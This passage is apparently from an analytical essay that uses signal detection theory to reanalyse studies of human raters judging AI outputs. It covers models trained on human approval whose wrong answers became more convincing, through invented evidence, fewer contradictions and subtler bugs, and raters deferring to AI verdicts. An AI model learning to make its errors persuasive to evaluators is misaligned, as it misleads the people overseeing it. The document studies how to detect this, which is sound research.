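If raters judged each of the 250 questions once per model, the change in the error rate has a sampling error of about 9 points either way. The 15.8-point gap with the task-specific reward is far outside that range, and the 9.3-point gap in programming is at its edge. The 6.6-point gap with the general reward is within the range, so leniency alone remains possible there on this test.

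When half of the outputs are correct, a rater's error rate is ½[1 − (H − F)]. A moderate change of cutoff barely affects it because H and F move together, so in the reading task a rise in the error rate is a nearly direct sign of lost discrimination. In Wen and colleagues' per-rater tests for that task, the error rate rose for 76% of raters with the general reward (p = 0.003). Leniency is therefore an unlikely explanation there too, although the test does not account for differences between questions.

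The programming test (p = 0.049) is harder to interpret. Only 35% of programs were correct, so leniency alone would have raised the error rate by about five points, and rejecting "no change" does not rule out leniency as the only cause. If the researchers ran this test on the balanced sample without reweighting it, this problem disappears, because about half of those programs were correct.

### How much the assumptions matter

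The published false-positive rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, and they differ slightly from what the overall figures for a typical batch imply. With the general reward, the published rate rose by 23.5 points, but the changes in approval and error imply a rise of about 17 points across all wrong outputs. In programming, the published rise of 18 points is smaller than the implied rise of about 22.

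Some of this is probably chance. The overall figures rely partly on the 50 reweighted questions per comparison that only one model got right, and a few unusual verdicts on those could move the rates by several points.

The estimated d′ falls whichever false-positive rates are used. With the published rates after training instead of the implied ones, it falls by 0.36 for the general reward, 0.81 for the task-specific reward and 0.67 for programming. Moving the starting F ten points up or down, while keeping the published error rate, gives falls of 0.36 to 0.39, 0.80 to 0.84 and 0.57 to 0.65, in the same order. The criterion is less stable. Depending on which false-positive rates are used, it is −0.40 or −0.58 after training with the general reward, and −0.22 or −0.08 in programming.

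Unequal curves could also make leniency look like a loss of discrimination, but only if they were extremely unequal. With the general reward, z(H) rose by only 0.16 for each unit rise in z(F), whereas slopes in memory tests average about 0.8. In programming z(H) did not rise at all, and with the task-specific reward it fell. Normal curves cannot produce a slope of zero or less. Sampling error makes these slopes very uncertain. An ROC curve would give a better estimate, but nobody can plot one because Wen and colleagues report the raters' confidence only for wrong outputs.

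The estimates also pool all the raters, which lowers d′ when raters or outputs vary. This could look like a loss of discrimination only if training made them vary much more. To shrink d′ from 0.94 to 0.35 in programming, training would have to add about six times the variance already present. Pooling can turn a positive d′ negative only if raters or outputs differ in discrimination as well as leniency, and some have a d′ below zero.

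The faults that Chandna and colleagues found in the training do not affect this arithmetic.

### Showing raters an AI's verdict

The same analysis can separate the effects of AI help on raters. In a fact-checking study at Google DeepMind, Jain and colleagues split raters' accuracy by whether an AI fact-checker had judged a sentence correctly. They focused on 280 sentences about which the AI was unsure. The AI judged 60.5% of these correctly, while people working alone in an earlier round had judged 71.3% correctly.

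A sentence was either accurate or inaccurate, so a rater who got it right when the AI was right must have agreed with the AI, and a rater who got it wrong when the AI was wrong must also have agreed. H is therefore the raters' accuracy when the AI was right, and F is one minus their accuracy when it was wrong. (A few of these agreements are really abstentions, which the study scored as mistakes.)

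Jain and colleagues randomly split a pool of raters between ten versions of the task. Three of them show the main contrast.

| What raters saw | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence alone | 71.3% | 38.5% | 0.85 | −0.13 |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 36.0% | 1.18 | −0.23 |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 55% | 0.95 | −0.60 |

The last F is an estimate. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were right 69.8% of the time overall and 86% of the time when the AI was right, so they must have been right about 45% of the time when it was wrong. The study's regression coefficient for this group gives a similar figure, about 43%.

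Showing people evidence without a verdict raised discrimination (d′) by 0.32 over that of people working alone and hardly moved the criterion. Adding the reasoning and verdicts made people much more willing to agree with the AI, but left d′ only 0.10 above that of people working alone. With around 1,200 judgments per group, the 0.10 difference is well within sampling error, while the 0.32 difference probably is not. Jain and colleagues call the effect of the verdicts over-reliance, which in signal detection terms is mostly leniency.

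People working alone had a criterion of −0.13 because the sentences the AI got right were also easier for them. They never saw its verdict, so this value does not show leniency toward the AI.

The leniency barely lowered these raters' overall accuracy. For a d′ of 0.95 and an AI that is right 60.5% of the time, the formula puts the most accurate cutoff at a c of −0.45, close to the −0.60 they adopted. They were also slightly more accurate than people working alone (69.8% against 67.3%). But they agreed with more than half of the AI's mistakes, which defeats the purpose if their job is to catch them.

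Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their verdicts were right, but this did not remove the effect. People working alone caught somewhat more of the AI's mistakes with the bonus (67.1% against 61.4%). Those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still caught far fewer, only about 40% as estimated by the regression.

In a later round, after the raters had more practice, people working alone judged 74.1% of the same 280 sentences correctly. Those who saw everything, including the AI's stated confidence, judged 70.0% correctly. A shift toward leniency as large as the earlier one would explain little of this drop. If d′ was about 1.25, moving c from −0.13 to −0.60 would lower accuracy by less than half a point, and a four-point drop would require a c of about −1.15. Either the practised raters deferred to the AI much more than the earlier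 ones had, or the display also made them worse at telling its correct verdicts from its wrong ones.

### When there are more than two answers

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports the same kind of split, but the conversion doesn't work there because many of the questions had more than two possible answers. On the 122 low-confidence questions, the AI help was the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

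| | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| With the AI's two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |

Someone who misses a question that the AI also missed may have given a different wrong answer. Unaided people got 80.7% of such questions wrong, but treating that rate as an F would give them a d′ of about −1.0, which would absurdly imply that people are strongly drawn to AI mistakes they haven't seen.

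The conversion still gives H, since there is only one right answer to agree on. H rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. Without knowing whether F rose too, we can't tell whether the gain came from better discrimination, more leniency or both.

The study reports that people adopted a suggestion 77.0% of the time when the AI was right and 61.0% when it was wrong. Treating these rates as H and F gives a d′ of 0.46 and a lenient c of −0.51, but they do not measure approval of a single verdict. Of the people who adopted a suggestion when the AI was wrong, 22.0% still answered correctly, so some of the suggestions must have been right. People may have chosen the second suggestion, or the suggestions may have differed from the answer the researchers scored, which was the most common of 20 separate responses. People working alone saw no suggestions, so there is no baseline for measuring a change.

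The study infers over-reliance because accuracy rose significantly only when the AI was right. But the gains when the AI was right and when it was wrong differ by 12.1 points, and their published intervals imply a margin of error of about 14 points on that difference, so the help may have been equally useful in both cases. The high rate of adopting wrong suggestions is better evidence of leniency than the uneven gains.

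## If measured sensitivity falls, have the raters become worse?

The raters have not necessarily become worse. d′ depends on both the rater and the set of outputs, so it can fall when either changes. In Friedman and colleagues' small study, for example, the same professionals had a d′ of 0.99 on medium-length answers and about zero on short ones, and their skill cannot have changed that much from one answer to the next.

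### Four ways for d′ to fall

When d′ falls after a developer trains a model, the raters may have lost skill or put in less effort. Alternatively, wrong outputs may have become more convincing, or correct outputs less clear. Training may also have removed the errors that were easy to spot and left the hard ones, in which case d′ falls even though the raters and the remaining errors have not changed.

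The table starts with the rater from the first section and lets each cause lower d′ by 0.44.

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| The rater's impressions become noisier | 72% | 36% | 0.93 | −0.11 |
| Wrong outputs become more convincing | 80% | 47% | 0.93 | −0.38 |
| Correct outputs become less clear | 66% | 30% | 0.93 | +0.06 |
| Easy errors disappear | 80% | 47% | 0.93 | −0.38 |

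The last row matches the row for more convincing errors, so we cannot use H and F to distinguish those two causes. But a fall in H with no change in F suggests that correct outputs have become less clear.

The rates are less useful for ruling out lazy raters, because putting in less effort does not always make every judgment noisier. Suppose each test a programmer writes has a 30% chance of exposing a wrong program. Four tests would miss 24% of wrong programs and two would miss 49%, while correct programs would pass either way. Halving the number of tests therefore roughly doubles F and does not change H, which is also what would happen if the errors became more convincing.

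Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) provide the best evidence that training can make outputs less clear. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, they trained a model on school mathematics and rewarded it only for reaching the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution were slower and less accurate than they were with solutions from the starting model. The published averages combine correct and wrong solutions, so some of the drop in the contractors' accuracy may come from wrong solutions. The drop was largest on questions the model could not reliably solve.

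Kirchner and colleagues then changed the reward to favour correct solutions that a much smaller model rated as convincing. After several rounds of this training, contractors judged the solutions about as accurately as they had judged the starting model's, although the model now solved many more problems. The earlier decline therefore seems to have come from the solutions, not the contractors.

### When only the easy errors disappear

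Suppose a model produces 100 correct outputs and 100 wrong ones. Half of the errors are obvious, and raters approve 10% of them. The other half are subtle, and raters approve 60%. A developer then fixes all the obvious errors and changes nothing else.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs approved | 80 of 100 | 120 of 150 |
| Obvious errors approved | 5 of 50 | none left |
| Subtle errors approved | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
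| False-positive rate | 35% | 60% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.23 | 0.59 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.23 | −0.55 |
| False-discovery rate | 30% | 20% |

The false-positive rate rises by 25 points, about as much as in Wen and colleagues' reading task, and d′ falls by half. Yet no output has changed in a way that would mislead anyone. Raters now approve five fewer wrong outputs, and an approved output is more likely to be correct.

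Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, found signs of this effect in models that answer questions about images. Five volunteers judged each claim about a picture, and each person had 20 seconds. The researchers called a false claim obvious if at least four people caught it, and elusive if no more than two did or if three did but took a long time. They then trained three models, rewarding only correct answers. In one model, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, wrong answers fell by 58% on the obvious items and by 36% on the elusive ones.

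Ten people then judged 200 false sentences from that model's image descriptions, 100 written before training and 100 after, without knowing which version had written them. They caught 70% of the errors from before training and 60% of those from after.

A change in the mix of errors could explain about half of that drop. If the test items had the same proportions as the full dataset, elusive errors rose from 48% to 59% of the model's wrong answers. If people catch 90% of obvious errors and 45% of elusive ones, that shift lowers detection by about five percentage points.

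Another result fits this explanation less well. Pang and colleagues trained another version with larger penalties for errors on items that people find hard to check. By the same calculation, 55% of its wrong answers were elusive, which is still more than before training. People should therefore have caught slightly fewer than 70% of its errors, but they caught 77%. Two categories may be too coarse to describe how hard an error is to spot, or the penalties may have changed how the model words its mistakes. Answering the test items is also a different task from describing images, and 100 sentences per version is a small sample.

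### The moving midpoint

In the example above, the raters did not become more lenient, although the fall in c from −0.23 to −0.55 makes it look as if they did. As in the first section's case of pure loss, c fell because the midpoint between the curves moved while the cutoff stayed the same.

For example, if we put the cutoff at zero on the scale of the rater in the first section, the curve of wrong outputs is centred at −0.52 and the curve of correct outputs at +0.84. The midpoint is +0.16, so c is −0.16. If wrong outputs become more convincing by 0.44, their curve moves to −0.08 and the midpoint to +0.38. The rater still approves everything above zero, but c is now −0.38.

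When wrong outputs become more convincing by some amount, d′ falls by that amount and c falls by half of it. When correct outputs become less convincing by some amount, d′ also falls by that amount, but c rises by half of it. If a researcher has good reason to think that the correct outputs have not changed, they can avoid the problem by measuring the cutoff from the centre of the correct outputs' curve. This distance is z(H), which stays at 0.84 here.

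### Polished outputs and lenient raters

Training may also give correct and wrong answers the same confident style. As the first section explained, the rates then change exactly as they would if the rater had become more lenient.

In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, Witt, Taylor and colleagues use the Müller-Lyer illusion to demonstrate the problem. In the illusion, a line looks longer if the tails at its ends point outward and shorter if they point inward. Their simulated observers had to tell a 7 cm line from a 5 cm one, and always answered "long" if the line looked longer than 6 cm. The tails changed c but not d′. If the tails alter the apparent length by 0.8 cm, as in the paper's illustration, d′ is 1.67 with either kind, while c is −0.67 for outward tails and +0.67 for inward ones. Someone who saw only the results could easily conclude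 that the tails had changed the observers' willingness to say "long".

Moving either curve also moves the midpoint between them, so c does not reflect decisions alone when it is measured from that midpoint. This contradicts Witt and colleagues' further claim that c does reflect decisions alone if only one curve moves.

*Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* describes the same ambiguity in vision research. Scientists in that field can sometimes resolve it by recording from neurons, but there is no comparable recording of how convincing an argument seems.

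The ambiguity is easier to see when the rater is a language model with fixed weights, which cannot get tired or relax its standards between batches. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 language models judged solutions that the same 15 models had written. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, approved 32% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The judges also tended to approve slightly more of the correct solutions when a stronger model had written them. If a human rater started approving more of both the wrong and the correct solutions, it would look partly like leniency, but here only the solutions had changed.

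### Raters and outputs in the main experiment

Wen and colleagues' design makes it unlikely that their raters simply became worse. The same people judged both models' outputs without knowing which was which, so a general loss of skill would have affected both. Programming raters also put at least as much effort into the trained model's programs as into the other model's. With the task-specific reward, d′ probably fell below zero, and lost skill or effort would only bring it down to zero. However, Wen and colleagues do not report whether raters saw the two models' outputs in mixed order. If they judged the trained model's outputs later, fatigue could have contributed.

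Blinding also helps with the unknown cutoff. If raters could not tell the models apart, they probably applied one cutoff to both, so we can infer from the approval rates how far each curve moved. By the previous section's estimates, training made wrong outputs more convincing by 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations in all three comparisons. Correct outputs hardly changed in two of them and became about 0.2 standard deviations less convincing in the third, the reading task with the task-specific reward. Raters may still have recognised the trained model's style and trusted it more, but that would also be a response to the outputs.

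Wen and colleagues read the outputs and the raters' comments to find out what had changed. In the reading task, both models' arguments included made-up evidence, but the starting model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or made no sense. Its arguments also contained contradictions, and one supported answer A at the start and answer B by the end. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and their logical mistakes were harder to notice. Its wrong programs were harder to read, as described earlier, and contained fewer of the common mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

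Several of these changes remove a warning sign without adding anything persuasive. An argument that no longer contradicts itself is better in one respect, even if its conclusion is wrong. Raters would approve more such arguments whether the model had learned to exploit human weaknesses or only to write more coherently. Chandna and colleagues offer another explanation for the invented evidence, suggesting that a model that saw only a fragment of each story may have learned to hide this by making up quotations and facts.

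### What matching on questions controls

Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rate only from questions that both models got wrong. This would have prevented the misleading result in the example with obvious and subtle errors. The questions with obvious errors would have been excluded because the trained model answers them correctly, and the rate on the remaining questions would have been 60% both before and after training.

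However, two models can fail the same question in different ways. Suppose the starting model's program crashes on its first run, and the trained model's program works except on one rare kind of input. Both are wrong, so the question stays in the comparison. If raters approve 10% of programs with the first kind of bug and 60% of programs with the second, the false-positive rate on such questions rises by 50 percentage points because the new errors are harder to spot.

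This is much less of a concern in the reading task, where two models that get a question wrong have chosen the same answer and differ only in their arguments. The reading results are therefore better evidence that errors were presented more convincingly. The programming results could come from subtler bugs, less readable code or both.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues matched on questions too, by comparing only problems that every model got wrong at least once. Wrong solutions were still approved more often when they came from stronger models. Stronger models made fewer surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, and more often made a mistake early in a solution and then followed it consistently. Matching on questions therefore rules out easier questions as the cause, but it doesn't rule out a change in the type of mistake.

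### Rating the same outputs again

The simplest way to check whether raters have changed is to have them judge a fixed set of outputs at intervals. If d′ falls equally on the fixed set and on new outputs, the raters have become worse. If it falls only on new outputs, those outputs have become harder to judge.

Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study happens to provide an example. People working without AI help judged the same 280 sentences in three successive rounds, with accuracy of 71.3%, 67.3% and 74.1%. The differences must therefore come from the raters, their working conditions or chance. A developer who compared one round before training with one after it could mistake a change this large for an effect of training.

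Raters who see an output twice may remember it. To avoid this, researchers can divide the fixed set at random into several parts and use a different part each time. They can also mix a few of these outputs into the beginning and end of a long session to see whether raters tire. Psychologists call the drop in detection during prolonged attention the vigilance decrement, and *Beyond detection rate* analyses it with signal detection theory.

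### Crossing raters with outputs

A fixed set cannot show whether experience with one model's outputs helps raters judge another's. To test this, researchers can have experienced and newly hired raters judge outputs from the model before and after its training. The table shows invented d′ values for three possible results.

| | Experienced raters, old outputs | Experienced raters, new outputs | New raters, old outputs | New raters, new outputs |
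|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced raters have declined | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| New outputs are harder to judge | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Experience does not carry over | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the last row, experienced raters have learned the old model's typical mistakes and do no better than beginners when the mistakes change. A researcher who tested only experienced raters would conclude that the new outputs were harder, although beginners find both sets equally hard. This could matter in practice because people who work with one model for months learn its typical mistakes.

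Zhou, Xu and colleagues used a full crossing of this kind, but their raters were language models. Wen and colleagues had the same people judge both models' outputs, which gives one row of the crossing. They did not compare raters with different amounts of experience.

### Measuring difficulty separately

To tell whether training made errors more persuasive or only shifted the mix toward harder ones, researchers need a measure of each error's difficulty that does not come from the raters in the main study. They can then calculate the false-positive rate at each difficulty level. In the example above, the rate stays at 10% for obvious errors and 60% for subtle ones. If training had made errors more persuasive, the rate would rise within the levels.

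Pang and colleagues came close to this design by having separate volunteers measure difficulty, but they report detection of the model's own errors only as an overall rate. Their volunteers also judged each claim as written, so the measure combines the difficulty of the error with the effect of its wording. If researchers measured a trained model's outputs this way, persuasive wording would count as difficulty, and comparing raters within difficulty levels would hide the effect they were looking for.

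The share of the full test suite that a program fails is one measure of how wrong it is, and it does not depend on wording. In one pair described earlier, the trained model's program failed more of the suite than the starting model's but passed every test that its rater wrote. This is hard to explain if only slightly wrong programs were left, but a single pair proves little, and one obscure bug can make a program fail many tests.

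Another approach is to keep the error and rewrite the text around it. If people approve the same mistake more often in the trained model's style than in the starting model's, the style is responsible for the difference. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reports a related test on seven models. Further training and larger size made answers more accurate but did not make right answers easier to tell from wrong ones, and wrong answers sometimes became harder to recognize. Rewriting the explanations in a different style did not help, but adding relevant outside information did. This suggests that content matters more than style, but most of the raters were language models, and the rewriting was meant to expose errors rather than hide them.

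### Removing the time limit

Raters may miss an error because they run out of time or because it still looks right after a thorough check. A study could distinguish these causes by letting some raters take as long as they liked. If the difference in sensitivity between the two models disappeared for those raters, the trained model's errors would only take longer to find, and an employer could solve the problem by paying for more time.

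Time limits probably affected the existing results. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, raters on the reading task used all their time, and raters on the programming task used at least nine of their ten minutes on average, so many must have come close to the limit. Kirchner and colleagues' contractors had only 45 seconds for solutions that grew longer with training, so they may not have finished reading some. None of these studies repeated its comparison without a time limit.

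People with no time limit produced the gold labels for the reading task, so careful readers can find the right answers. But those readers had not first seen a model's argument for a wrong answer. An untimed study would need to show raters such arguments and pay them by the hour so that they have no reason to hurry.
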